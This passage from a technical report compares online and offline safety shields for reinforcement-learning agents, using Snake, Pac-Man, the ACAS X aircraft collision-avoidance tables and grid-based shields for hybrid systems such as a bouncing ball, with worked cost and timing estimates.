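Counting the snakes' decisions explains this better. The shield starts its calculation from the exact positions of both snakes. From then on, the shape of a snake of fixed length depends only on the turns it takes. At a four-way crossing, a snake has three ways to go, since it can't reverse into its own body. Three decisions therefore give 3³ = 27 possible routes for one snake and 27² = 729 combinations for two, whatever their length. With six decisions each, there are 531,441 combinations. A longer horizon therefore takes much more computation because it includes more decisions,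 while the length of the snakes matters little.

The size of the map doesn't appear in the formula. A maze with a thousand more corridors has a much larger full model, but the number of crossings within 15 steps of the snake stays about the same. The online method can therefore handle large maps, but this doesn't help with crowded ones, because every nearby opponent makes the local model larger.

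### The timing experiment

Könighofer and colleagues measured how long the shield took to build the near-future model and compute the risks. They used snakes of length 10 and 15 and every horizon from 10 to 29, and timed 200 computations for each setting on a laptop processor with 16 gigabytes of memory.

| Horizon | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 17 | under 1 s | under 1 s |
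| 20 | under 1 s | about 3 s |
| Near 30 | over 10 s | minutes |

If every corridor takes at least a second to cross, the shield can look 17 steps ahead and, going by these measurements, finish computing before the next decision. A factory robot that needs minutes for each task could use a horizon of nearly 30 steps.

The time grows exponentially with the horizon. Between 17 and 20 steps, the longest time at least triples, an increase of about 44% a step. If this continued for another nine steps, the longest time would reach 3 × 27 = 81 seconds at a horizon of 29, which fits the reported range of minutes. At this rate, a computer ten times as fast would add only about six steps to the horizon.

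The worst-case computation time may be longer than the longest of 200 measured times. If the 200 computations are independent and all finish within a second, the usual 95% bound still allows up to 1.5% of all computations to take longer. That may be fine in a game, but a forklift that makes hundreds of decisions a day could get several late answers daily.

### Six hours for a table, one second for a crossing

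To show the advantage of the online shield, Könighofer and colleagues compare these times with those for the Pac-Man shield of Jansen and colleagues, whose largest table took about six hours to compute. They describe the two cases as similar, with maps of comparable size, and mention that the Pac-Man calculation handled the four ghosts one at a time.

The comparison is loose in several ways. Pac-Man and the ghosts have no bodies, while Snake has one opponent and two long bodies. The Pac-Man horizon was ten steps, shorter than most of those in the Snake experiment. The hardware also differed, since the six hours come from a single core of an i7-4790K desktop processor, whereas Könighofer and colleagues mention a "standard notebook".

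The six hours cover every decision in the table, while the one second covers a single decision. The Pac-Man shield needed an average of 74 milliseconds per model-checking call. Nothing in the Snake results suggests that a single online computation takes less time than a single offline one, so the online shield saves time by doing fewer of them.

Könighofer and colleagues also argue that an offline shield for Snake would be infeasible at horizons close to 30. The 2020 paper says only that each decision state would need more than 10 seconds of computation on average. The 2022 version adds that there are thousands of decision states, so the whole computation would take days.

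| Decision states | Time at 10 s each |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours |
| 5,000 | 14 hours |
| 10,000 | 28 hours |
| 20,000 | 2.3 days |

At 10 seconds each, "thousands" of states would therefore take hours, or a day at the upper end. The computation would take several days only if there were tens of thousands of states or the average time per state were well above 10 seconds. A one-off computation of 14 hours is feasible for a robot that will work in the same building for years.

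But the number of states is probably much too low. Suppose a map has 20 crossings and 150 open cells. With the agent's head at a crossing and the other snake's head anywhere, there are 20 × 150 = 3,000 combinations of head positions. The snakes' bodies multiply that number. If each snake has passed three crossings along its present length, with three possible turns at each, there are 27 shapes per snake and about 2.2 million combinations in total. At 10 seconds each, they would take about 250 days. The same 2022 paper notes that the number of game configurations grows exponentially with the length of the snakes, which is hard to reconcile with a total in the thousands.

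A complete table does seem impractical for Snake, though the stated arithmetic doesn't establish this. The arithmetic also assumes that the offline program would analyse each decision state separately, without sharing work between states, as the Pac-Man program did.

### Ninety-six wins against fifty-four

The first learning experiment used a simple Q-learning agent and a shield with a horizon of 15. The agent earned 10 points for each apple and 50 for a win, and lost 100 for a defeat. During training it chose a random corridor 60% of the time. With the shield on, it never lost a game through a collision, and its rewards were high from the start. Könighofer and colleagues then played 100 games with each trained agent, keeping the shield on for the agent that had trained with it. The shielded agent won 96 games and the unshielded agent won 54.

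The agent without a shield had little chance of closing this large gap, because its only input was the distance to the next apple. It had no information about where the other snake was, so it could not learn to avoid that snake however long it trained. The experiment shows that an online shield can supply all the collision avoidance for an agent that has none, but not how much the shield would add to a capable agent.

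### What agents learn behind a shield

For the 2022 paper, Könighofer and colleagues trained neural-network agents that received the map, both snakes and the apples as input. One kind of agent earned most of its reward from apples and nothing for cutting off the opponent. The other, which they call reckless, earned 100 points for any win and only 10 for an apple, which gave it an incentive to get close to the other snake.

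They trained each kind in four ways: with no shield, with a shield that had a risk limit of 1%, and with what they call an informed shield, at a limit of either 1% or 50%. An informed shield also deducts 100 points for each action it blocks, so that the agent learns which actions are dangerous.

During training, every shielded agent earned more than the one without a shield. Every 10,000 training steps, Könighofer and colleagues also tested each agent for 1,000 games without a shield. But in these tests, the agents that had trained without a shield earned more and had fewer collisions than those that had trained with one. At the end of training, the researchers tested the reckless agents for 1,000 games both with and without a shield.

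| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with 1% shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, 1% limit | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, 1% limit | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, 50% limit | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, all four agents did about equally well. They never lost through a collision, only when the opponent finished its apples first. With the shield off, the agent trained with the ordinary shield won 172 fewer games than the agent trained without one.

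An agent learns to avoid collisions by crashing and losing points. An ordinary shield prevents these crashes, so the agent doesn't learn that a dangerous corridor is worse than a safe one. The informed shield's penalties only partly made up for this. Könighofer and colleagues suspect that the penalties come too early to be instructive, because they punish an action that *could* lead to a collision several steps later, while an unprotected agent loses points when it crashes. The shields may also have encouraged dangerous play. All three shielded agents in the reckless group had specialised in cutting off the opponent, which is a good way to win only if a shield prevents crashes.

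This result does not hold everywhere. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) trained agents on six grid tasks in which the agent couldn't see the whole situation. They computed their shields in advance, within minutes. In some runs, they removed the shield after the first 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes, either at once or gradually, by applying it with decreasing probability. The table gives the average number of episodes with a safety violation after training.

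| Training | Violations after training |
|---|---|
| No shield | 1,023 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 5 |
| Shield kept on | 0 |

Here the agents that had started with a shield ended up safer than those that had never had one. The most likely reason this result differs from the Snake result is that these agents kept learning after losing the shield. They had time to make mistakes and be penalised for them, and in the gradual version they were already competent and made the mistakes a few at a time. The Snake agents went straight from full protection to the test. The tasks and learning algorithms also differed, so it's unclear from the two studies how much each factor contributed.

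In both studies, only the agents that kept their shield had no violations. To stay free of violations, an agent with an online shield therefore needs the model checker and a computer to run it on for as long as it operates. The library by Pranger and Könighofer avoids this requirement by filling its table before training.

### Where the method stops working

Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that they give no upper bound on the computing time, so they can't rule out that the agent reaches a crossing before the shield has finished. They recommend the method for settings where the average time between decisions is longer than the average time for the analysis. Snake meets this weak condition with a horizon of 20 and corridors that take one second, yet some computations would finish two seconds late.

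Shortening the horizon would help with that, but Könighofer and colleagues advise keeping it longer than the distance between any two neighbouring crossings. With a shorter horizon, the calculation could stop partway along a corridor, where the agent has to keep going, and miss a danger at the far end.

The method also depends on decisions being rare. If every state is a decision state, as it would be for a robot that can change direction at each step, the agent has almost no time between decisions. The near-future model also becomes far larger, because the exponents n_a and n_e in the bound can be as large as the horizon. With three options at each of 15 steps, a single agent has about 14 million routes, and two agents have roughly 200 trillion combinations of routes. Könighofer and colleagues say that online shielding would probably not be applicable in such cases.

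Since the shield's answers can be late, the method is restricted to settings where the agent can do something else in the meantime, such as wait. The snake in the classic game never stops moving, so Snake qualifies only if the program pauses the game until the shield is ready. A warehouse robot can stop, but the other robots keep moving. In the grid example, a robot that stood still at the middle crossing on the right for four turns would have a 42% chance of being hit, more than if it had driven blindly into the middle corridor. Before the agent could rely on waiting, the shield would have to compute the risk of doing so.

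## Total work, look-ups and deadlines: a cost model

An offline shield analyses every covered state once, whereas an online shield may analyse some states many times and others never. Which of them does less computing depends on four quantities:

- N, the number of states the shield has to cover
- c, the time one analysis takes, in seconds
- M, the number of decisions the agent makes while the shield is in use
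- U, the number of distinct states in which the agent makes those decisions

The total computing times are then

offline: N × c

online: M × c

online with stored results: U × c

An online shield that stores nothing therefore does less work than an offline one only while M is smaller than N. An online shield that saves each result and looks it up when the agent returns to the same state is a look-up table filled on demand. U can't exceed M or N, so this shield never needs more analyses than either of the others.

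### The break-even point for Pac-Man

Jansen and colleagues' largest Pac-Man table took 269,426 model-checking calls at about 0.074 seconds each. If we count each call as one analysis, N × c is about 5.5 hours. The table below compares this with an online shield. For the column with stored results, we assume that each state the agent visits is drawn uniformly at random from all N states, so U is about N × (1 − e^(−M/N)).

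| Analyses needed (M) | Online, nothing stored | Online, results stored | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 12 minutes | 12 minutes | 5.5 hours |
| 100,000 | 2.1 hours | 1.7 hours | 5.5 hours |
| 269,426 | 5.5 hours | 3.5 hours | 5.5 hours |
| 1 million | 21 hours | 5.4 hours | 5.5 hours |
| 10 million | 8.6 days | 5.5 hours | 5.5 hours |

Real agents keep returning to the same places, so stored results should save more than this.

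One decision can take up to four calls, because the program checks each nearby ghost separately. At four calls per decision, the break-even point is about 67,000 decisions. The agents trained for 300 episodes. If an episode has 100 decisions, which is plausible for an agent that eats 84 dots or more, an online shield would need up to 120,000 calls. These would take two and a half hours, less than half the time the table took.

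But 300 episodes is a short training run. Könighofer and colleagues trained their neural-network Snake agents for 270,000 steps. That many steps would take 5.6 hours with one Pac-Man call per step, almost exactly the time needed to compute the table, and 22 hours with four. The shield also has to stay on after training, so M keeps growing for as long as the agent runs, whereas the offline computing time is fixed. The owner of a hundred identical robots in identical buildings can also copy one table to all of them.

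For some problems, the break-even point is too far away to matter. A table covering all four ghosts jointly would have about 3.2 × 10¹¹ decision states. At one decision a second, an agent would need about ten thousand years to make that many decisions.

Frequent changes to the map also favour the online shield. Suppose a warehouse rearranges its shelves every night, and a robot makes a decision every ten seconds. The online shield would check 8,640 decisions a day, which would take 11 minutes of computing at 74 milliseconds each. The offline shield would need a new table every night, which would take 5.5 hours to compute, mostly for situations that won't come up before the next rearrangement.

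### When one analysis covers every state

The formulas use the same c for both kinds of shield. This suits the Pac-Man program, which analysed each decision state separately. But if the whole model fits in memory, a single run of the backward recursion gives the risks for every state without repeating the work that neighbouring states share.

The time saved can be very large. Heck and colleagues needed less than a second to compute the lowest risks for each of their test models, the largest of which had 87,000 states. That is under 12 microseconds per state for the largest model, compared with 74 milliseconds for a Pac-Man call. The models and horizons differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Still, for a model of that size, an online shield that takes 74 milliseconds per decision would use more computing time in about 14 decisions than the whole offline computation.

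So when N is small, the table has an even larger advantage than the formulas give. The comparison between N and M matters only when the model is too big to analyse all at once.

### What stored results can save

Storing results helps only if the agent returns to the same state, and a state includes everything in the model. In Snake, an agent that returns to the same crossing is in a different state if the other snake is somewhere else, or if both heads are in the same positions but the bodies are bent differently. With millions of combinations, few states will recur, and U will stay close to M for a long time. The Pac-Man calculation considers one ghost at a time, so it has far fewer states and they recur often.

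The stored results are also valid only for the model that produced them. If someone blocks an aisle, the shield has to discard every result whose horizon reaches that aisle. A new estimate of how the other agents behave may invalidate them all.

*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that stores partial results that remain useful when the surroundings change. The paper's robot can see obstacles only within a small square around it, so the set of unsafe states changes as it moves. On the coarsest of the paper's three grids, the square has 20 × 20 cells, any of which may contain an obstacle. A purely offline shield would need a table for each of the 2⁴⁰⁰ possible arrangements of obstacles, while a purely online shield would solve a new safety game at every step.

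Corsi and colleagues instead compute 400 tables in advance, each for a single obstacle in one of the cells. At run time, the shield takes the tables for the cells that contain obstacles and keeps only the actions that all of them allow. This may leave some states with no action, for example when one table allows the robot only to turn left and another allows it only to turn right. The shield removes these states, then removes every action that could lead to one of them, and repeats this until nothing changes. The result allows exactly the same actions as a shield computed from scratch for all the obstacles.

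The preparation took about 3 minutes on the coarsest grid and 19 minutes on the finest. At run time, combining the tables took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, up to five times faster than starting from scratch. In the cost model, this limited advance work reduces c for each of the M decisions.

### Do look-ups cause delays?

Könighofer and colleagues also argued against offline shields on the grounds that look-ups in a huge database cause "significant delays" at run time, as they wrote in the abstract of their 2020 paper. They didn't measure how long a look-up takes in that paper or in the 2022 version. The 2022 abstract omits the delays, but the introduction still refers to "costly lookups". Jansen and colleagues had written that a shield can look up its probabilities efficiently, but they didn't measure this either.

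Look-up time depends mainly on where the table is stored. These are typical orders of magnitude for reading one entry from an arbitrary position.

| Location of the table | One read | Ten million reads |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory | 100 nanoseconds | 1 second |
| Solid-state drive | 0.1 milliseconds | 17 minutes |
| Hard disk | 10 milliseconds | 28 hours |

If the table is an array in main memory, the program can calculate an entry's address from the agents' positions and fetch the entry with one read. A hash table, which computes an approximate address from the state's description, usually needs only a few reads. The Pac-Man table takes up roughly 5 megabytes, so it fits easily in memory. Heck and colleagues' simplest shield, which uses precomputed risks, handled at least 2,200 queries a second, including the time to simulate the environment, so a query took less than half a millisecond.

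Compression adds some reads. In a binary decision diagram over 40 bits, a look-up follows at most 40 links, which would take about 4 microseconds in main memory.

The claim could hold for a table too large for main memory. The joint table for four ghosts would need about 10 terabytes, and each look-up from a hard disk might take 10 milliseconds. This would be too slow for a motor controller that acts a thousand times a second, and it would add more than a day to a training run with ten million decisions. Searching a long unsorted file at every decision could be slower still, though loading the file into a hash table once would fix that.

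Even a look-up from a hard disk is about seven times faster than one Pac-Man model-checking call. If look-ups are too slow, compressing the table or buying more memory is therefore usually better than recomputing the risks. The time it takes to fill a huge table and the space it takes up are stronger arguments against using one.

### Average time and worst-case time

Total computing time affects the electricity bill and the length of a training run. A running agent also needs each answer before its deadline. An offline shield can spend a minute on a difficult state before the run without delaying the agent, but an online shield that takes as long may miss the deadline.

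In Snake with a horizon of 20, the average computation took less than a second, and the longest of 200 took about three seconds. A thousand decisions would therefore need less than 17 minutes. But we can't tell from the average how often the shield would miss a one-second deadline. If the average were half a second, up to half of the computations could take a second or more. To be on time in all 200 cases, the shield would need corridors that take at least three seconds to cross, or a shorter horizon.

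An online shield's late answers are also likely to come in crowded situations, when the agent most needs the shield. An online Pac-Man shield could skip model checking when no ghost is within 20 cells, but it would need four calls, taking about 0.3 seconds in total, when all four ghosts are close. Running the four calls on four processor cores would reduce the wait to about 74 milliseconds, although the total work would stay the same.

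Storing results reduces the average computation time more than the worst-case time. The first visit to a state still takes the full time, and unusual states are the least likely to have stored results.

Other work on runtime enforcement, the wider field of programs that correct a system's behaviour while it runs, deals with a different kind of deadline. Some enforcers can hold back an event until it is safe to release, but an enforcer for a reactive system has to produce an output in the same cycle (Anand, Germerie Guizouarn and colleagues, 2025, *Prompt Runtime Enforcement*). *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues, 2016) describes an enforcer that edits a program's erroneous inputs and outputs as they occur. The enforcer added very little to the execution time, and proportionally less for larger programs.

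The word "prompt" in the title of the paper by Anand and colleagues refers to their enforcer's guarantee that a required property is never false for more than k steps in a row. If the property is that no request is waiting for a reply, then with k = 3 it may fail for three consecutive steps but must hold again at the fourth. This guarantee doesn't limit how long the enforcer may take to compute each step. Both enforcers also work from a required property of the system's behaviour, without calculating probabilities for other agents' moves, so their speed is no evidence that the Snake shield could meet its deadlines.

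### What to do when the answer is late

The simplest response is to wait. As the Snake example showed, this preserves the guarantee only if the environment also pauses or the shield has already calculated the risk of waiting. The analysis may also be out of date when it finishes. The Snake shield calculates risks for the moment the agent reaches the crossing, but two turns later the other snake has moved.

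A second option is to use the result for a shorter horizon. The shield could compute the risks for 5 steps, then 10, 15 and 20, and use the last result it finished. In Snake, the longest computing times grew by about 44% per step, so adding five steps makes the calculation take about six times as long. At that rate, the three shorter calculations together would add only about a fifth to the time for the 20-step one.

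A collision within 10 steps is also a collision within 20, so an action's risk never falls as the horizon grows. If an action exceeds an absolute limit at 10 steps, the shield can block it without waiting for the longer calculation. An action that passes at 10 steps may still fail at 20, so its guarantee covers only the first 10 steps.

With a relative threshold, the early result can wrongly block an action or wrongly allow one. Suppose two actions have risks of 0% and 10% over 10 steps, but 50% each over 20 steps. The shield blocks the second action at the 10-step horizon for any positive δ, but allows both actions at the 20-step horizon.

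The shield can do better by also calculating a pessimistic risk. The recursion normally gives a state at the edge of the horizon a risk of zero unless it is already unsafe. The pessimistic version gives it a risk of 100% unless the agent is known to be able to stay safe from there forever. In the corridor with two robots, only the bay meets that condition. The two versions give these risks for driving out of the bay:

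| Steps calculated | Ordinary risk | Pessimistic risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 2% | 28% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 11.8% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 3.9% |

The lowest achievable risk of ever crashing after driving out lies between the two figures. With a limit of 5%, the shield can allow the action after five steps of calculation. If the deadline comes after four, the shield can't yet determine whether the action is within the limit, so it blocks the action and the robot stays in the bay. A missed deadline therefore makes the shield stricter without weakening its guarantee. The method depends on knowing some safe states in advance, because without any, the pessimistic risk stays at 100% however long the calculation runs.

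The third option is to fall back on a stored action, such as braking. This guarantees safety only if someone has checked that the action is safe in the agent's current state.

The shield can take a better fallback action from its previous analysis. The recursion already found the safest choice in every later state within the horizon, and the shield can save these choices. Suppose the robot drives out of the bay based on a two-step analysis and ends up in Near before the shield has a new result. The saved choice for Near is to reverse, and the 2% risk calculated for driving out already includes the risk of reversing from Near. The old guarantee therefore still holds, but only for the rest of the old horizon, and the saved choices run out after a few late results in a row.

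The shield of Corsi and colleagues avoids this limit. Each time it combines its tables, it treats everything outside the visible square as an obstacle. The resulting shield can keep the robot safe inside the square forever, whatever lies beyond. When the robot moves, the shield computes a replacement for the new view. If the replacement has no safe action for the robot's current position, because a newly visible obstacle leaves too little room to turn, the robot keeps using the old shield until a replacement has one. Corsi and colleagues proved that this is safe and that the robot always has an action available, provided the obstacles don't move.

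The same reasoning applies when the replacement is late, though they didn't test this case. Delays would matter in practice because one step of their robot model lasts 0.1 seconds, while the average online computation took up to a few seconds on a personal computer. The robot would therefore have to take many steps under an old shield. It would stay safe but might not get far, since the old shield confines it to the square it saw when the computation began. Even without simulated delays, their robot sometimes got stuck.

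## Tables over continuous states: aircraft collision avoidance and hybrid systems

A table can have an entry for every square in a maze, but an aircraft's speed and position can take infinitely many values. Building a table for an aircraft therefore requires dividing the range of each variable into intervals. The combinations of intervals form a grid of cells, and all the states in a cell share one table entry.

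With g intervals for each of d variables, the grid has g^d cells.

| Intervals per variable | 2 variables | 5 variables | 7 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| 20 | 400 | 3.2 million | 1.28 billion |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10 billion | 100 trillion |

A ball's height and speed can be described with two variables. Two aircraft flying at the same altitude take five, and the aircraft table below has seven. An extra variable multiplies the size of the table, much as an extra ghost did in Pac-Man, but here greater precision also enlarges it. Halving the width of every cell gives 4 times as many cells with two variables and 128 times as many with seven.

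### A table that advises pilots

Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its logic is a large collection of hand-written rules. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes a successor, ACAS X, that replaces the rules with a table computed in advance.

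The model is an MDP with up to 10 million states, which describe the positions and velocities of the two aircraft. The actions are to issue one of the possible advisories or none. A near mid-air collision has a large cost, an alert has a small one, and reversing an earlier advisory adds a further cost. The calculation works backwards from the moment of a possible collision, like the recursion for the two robots in the corridor, but with expected costs in place of risks.

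This takes about 10 minutes on one processor thread, and the table occupies about 300 MB. For 10 million states, that is 60 microseconds per state, less than a thousandth of the time the Pac-Man program takes for one model-checking call. The time per state is so short because a single run of the recursion covers the whole model.

In flight, the system consults the table once a second. Its sensors are imprecise, so it works with a set of possible states, each with a weight. It looks up the scores for each state and chooses the advisory with the best weighted average score.

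The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, can also advise turns, which takes a much larger table. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, list the seven variables of the table for turns:

- the distance to the other aircraft
- the direction in which it lies
- its heading relative to one's own
- one's own speed
- the other aircraft's speed
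- the time until the two lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The five advisories are "clear of conflict" and turns to the left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The table stores a score for each advisory at each of 120 million grid points, or 600 million numbers in total. The last two variables have 45 combinations of values, which leaves about 2.7 million combinations for the other five. That is an average of 19 values per variable, which is coarse for a distance or a heading. When the measured state falls between grid points, the system uses the scores of the nearest point.

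The table covers one intruder at a time. When there are several, the system looks up the scores for each and either adds them or uses the worst. This has the same weakness as treating Pac-Man's ghosts separately, because each score is calculated as if the aircraft will later take the best actions for dealing with that intruder alone.

ACAS X isn't a shield in the strict sense, because it advises pilots and can't block their actions. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one pilot followed TCAS and the other followed a conflicting instruction from an air traffic controller. The ACAS X model allows for such behaviour by giving some probability to a wide range of pilot responses. The table also has no risk limit. It minimises a total cost in which many unnecessary alerts can outweigh a small chance of collision.

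ACAS Xa, the version for large crewed aircraft, now has regulatory approval. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022) added it to the international standards as an alternative to the current TCAS logic. In Europe, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) lets operators of turbine aeroplanes that weigh over 5,700 kg or can carry more than 19 passengers install either system, but it excludes unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, has a separate standard from EUROCAE, the European body for aviation electronics standards, called *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu* (2020). EUROCAE (2026) describes a further standard, for helicopters.

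### From two gigabytes to two megabytes

The full ACAS Xu table for turns takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Its developers removed grid points where the scores change smoothly, which shrank it by a factor of 180, to just over 2 GB. Any modern computer can hold that, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so Julian and colleagues wanted a version that would run on the old hardware. They estimated that it would have to fit in less than 120 MB.

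They first tried decision trees, which apply a series of tests, such as whether the distance is below 5,000 feet, and store average scores at the end of each path. Trees of up to 100 MB chose a different advisory from the table at more than 6% of the grid points. A neural network with about 600,000 parameters needed only 2.4 MB, a thousandth of the table's size, and disagreed with the table at 2% of the points, which is still about 2.4 million points.

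The network took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. With up to 30 intruders and several possible states for each, the system may need hundreds of evaluations within its one-second deadline. Julian and colleagues therefore trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to the loss of vertical separation. Only one network has to run for any given state, so producing an advisory took 3% less time than with the table.

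The first set of small networks was less safe than the table. In 10 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.85 in 10,000, compared with 1.47 for the table. Two changes to the training lowered the networks' probability to 1.45. If every encounter counts equally, that is 1,451 near collisions for the networks and 1,472 for the table, a difference that could be due to chance. The final networks gave fewer alerts than the table but reversed their advice more often, in 3.1% of encounters instead of 2.7%.

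A compressed copy can match or beat the original table. Julian and colleagues attribute this to the network's scores varying smoothly between grid points, whereas the nearest-point rule makes them jump. In one simulated encounter, the networks alerted seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided a near collision.

### What can be checked before take-off

A table is finite, so a program can check every entry. It could, for instance, list those where an intruder is close and "clear of conflict" has the best score. At a microsecond per grid point, checking all 120 million would take two minutes. The check also covers the states between grid points, because each one uses the scores of the nearest point.

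This works only if the aircraft's state is known exactly. When the system averages over several possible states, it may choose an advisory that isn't the best in any of them. The scores in this example are invented.

| Possible state | Strong left | Clear of conflict | Strong right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Average of A and B | 5 | 8 | 5 |

Both states call for a turn, but the average favours no alert. A complete check would also have to cover such mixtures.

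A neural network has to be verified as a whole, because it computes new scores for states between the grid points. Julian and colleagues suggest an algorithm called Reluplex, which treats the network as a system of equations and searches for an input that breaks a stated requirement, such as "always alert when an intruder is nearby". If no such input exists, the requirement is proved for every input. The search is difficult because each hidden unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. One of the small networks has 270 hidden units, which gives 2²⁷⁰, or about 10⁸¹, combinations of on and off. Most of them can never occur, but the algorithm still has to rule them out.

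Julian and colleagues left such proofs to future work. Researchers have since tested verification methods on a set of 45 ACAS Xu networks with 300 hidden units each, and *MUC-G4* (2025) still uses this set.

Knowing which advisory the system will give isn't enough to tell whether the aircraft will stay apart, so the developers of ACAS X ran simulations. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, report nine rounds of testing and adjustment in fifteen months. They generated millions of encounters from a model based on nine months of US radar data, and replayed more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had raised an alert.

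The main measure was the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. This ratio was 3.60% for TCAS and 1.48% for ACAS X. In a separate count of near collisions caused by the system itself, ACAS X had half as many as TCAS.

Testing also showed that the first three versions gave fewer alerts than TCAS overall but more of the disruptive kind, which tell a pilot to climb or descend. The developers raised the penalty for these alerts and recomputed the table, and the ninth version gave 28% fewer of them than TCAS. By contrast, a few changes to the hand-written rules of TCAS had taken nearly six years to develop and validate.

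Replaying real flights can also expose gaps in the model. In the 2012 tests, ACAS X issued 10,363 advisories to aircraft approaching parallel runways, while TCAS issued 7,580. Kochenderfer and colleagues traced the difference to the model, which didn't include such approaches. Checking each table entry would not have revealed the omission, because the entries were correct for the model.

An online shield could go through the same simulations, but checking every answer it might give would require computing them all beforehand, which amounts to building the table. A table also stays the same after testing. Regulators can certify it, and manufacturers can install an updated table without changing any code.

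### Safe cells for a bouncing ball

ACAS Xu stores scores for single points, and its nearest-point rule is based on the assumption that nearby states are similar. A shield meant to guarantee safety can't rely on this assumption, because any action it allows in a cell must be safe from every state in that cell.

In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) compute such shields for systems that mix continuous motion with sudden jumps. Their running example is a bouncing ball, whose height and velocity change continuously in the air. When it hits the ground, its velocity reverses at once and it loses 3% to 15% of its speed. A player must keep the ball from ever coming to rest, and chooses every 0.1 seconds whether to hit it downwards, which works only if the ball is at least 4 metres up.

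The method has four steps.

1. Divide the range of heights and velocities into equal square cells.
2. In each cell, pick a regular pattern of points, for example 4 × 4. For each point and each action, simulate the next 0.1 seconds and note the cell in which the ball ends up. Where the outcome is random, use the worst case, such as the greatest loss of speed, or sample the random values as well.
3. Mark as safe every cell that contains no unsafe state. Then remove each cell in which every action can lead to a cell that isn't marked, and repeat until there are no more cells to remove.
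4. In each remaining cell, allow the actions that lead only to remaining cells.

The third step solves the safety game from the start of this report, with physics as the player's opponent. The opponent's available moves are the cells that at least one sampled point reached.

The grid makes the shield stricter than necessary. If one corner of a cell leads to danger, the shield treats the whole cell as dangerous, which can also rule out other cells that lead into it. If the cells are too large, there may be no safe cells left. Smaller cells reduce this effect, but the shield then takes longer to compute.

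| System | Cells | Points per dimension | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 900,000 | 4 | 2 min 14 s |
| Bouncing ball | 3.6 million | 4 | 19 min |
| Car following another car | 1.5 million | 4 | 36 min |
| Voltage converter | 7.0 million | 4 | 1 h 19 min |
| Oil pump | 1.1 million | 4 | 5 h 23 min |

With two actions and 16 points per cell, the finer ball grid required about 115 million simulations, or about 100,000 a second. The oil pump took longest despite its modest number of cells because it has the most variables. The number of points per cell, like the number of cells, grows exponentially with the number of variables.

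### What sampling costs in certainty

Sampling can err in the other direction. If a state between the sampled points leads to a dangerous cell, the program may miss it and allow an unsafe action. The theorem that proves the shield safe requires a complete list of reachable cells, which sampling can't guarantee.

Brorholt and colleagues tested the shields by letting an agent choose at random among the allowed actions for a million runs. On the coarser ball grid, a shield based on 2 × 2 points per cell let the ball come to rest. A shield based on 4 × 4 points had no failures.

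A million runs without a failure show, with 99% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 5 in a million. This matches the 99.9995% safety that Brorholt and colleagues report for most of their systems. For the ball they report 99.9999%, which would take about five million failure-free runs to show with the same confidence. Each run covers two minutes of play, and a year contains about 260,000 two-minute periods, so a million runs without a failure are still consistent with roughly one failure a year.

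The experiment used a random agent because a trained one might have learned to avoid danger and so wouldn't test the shield as hard. For the ball, a trained agent seems just as likely to test the shield harder. A random agent hits the ball half the times it can, which keeps the ball moving fast. An agent trained to hit as rarely as possible would let the ball slow down until the shield had to step in, which is when a missed cell would matter.

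Using too few samples also gave a misleading result for the voltage converter, but in a different way. On the coarsest grid, sampling 2 points per dimension produced a shield with no failures in testing. With 3 or 4 points, the program found more reachable cells and classified the starting state as unsafe. The first shield may have been safe in practice, since the grid overstates danger, but the program produced it only because the sampling had missed some reachable cells.

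The alternative is to calculate a region that certainly contains every reachable state. For the ball, Brorholt and colleagues did this with JuliaReach. The calculation took 41 hours on the finer grid, about 130 times as long as sampling. A first attempt with larger time steps took 24 hours and ended with the starting state marked unsafe. On the coarser grid, the tool couldn't establish that any safe strategy existed. The ball is also relatively easy to analyse, because the equations for its flight are linear.

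With an offline shield, a user can choose to spend 41 hours once to get a proof. An online shield that had to answer every 0.1 seconds would not have time to do this.

### Merging cells that allow the same actions

Neighbouring cells usually allow the same actions, so a shield doesn't need a separate entry for each. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that merges such cells into larger rectangles and stores the result as a decision tree.

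| System | Cells | Rectangles after merging | Merging time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 2,972 | 53 s |
| Voltage converter | 136,800 | 571 | 21 s |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 60 | 1.5 s |
| Water tank | 168 | 24 | 0.1 s |

The figure for the ball makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because half of the cells describe a ball that has already stopped, and these cells are all unsafe from the beginning.

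Unlike the decision trees for ACAS Xu, these trees reproduce the original table exactly, so merging preserves any guarantee the shield had. Exact reproduction is easier for a shield of this kind because it stores only a set of allowed actions at each point. With two actions there are only four possible sets, and large areas share the same one. ACAS Xu needs scores, which differ slightly from point to point, because it averages them over uncertain positions.

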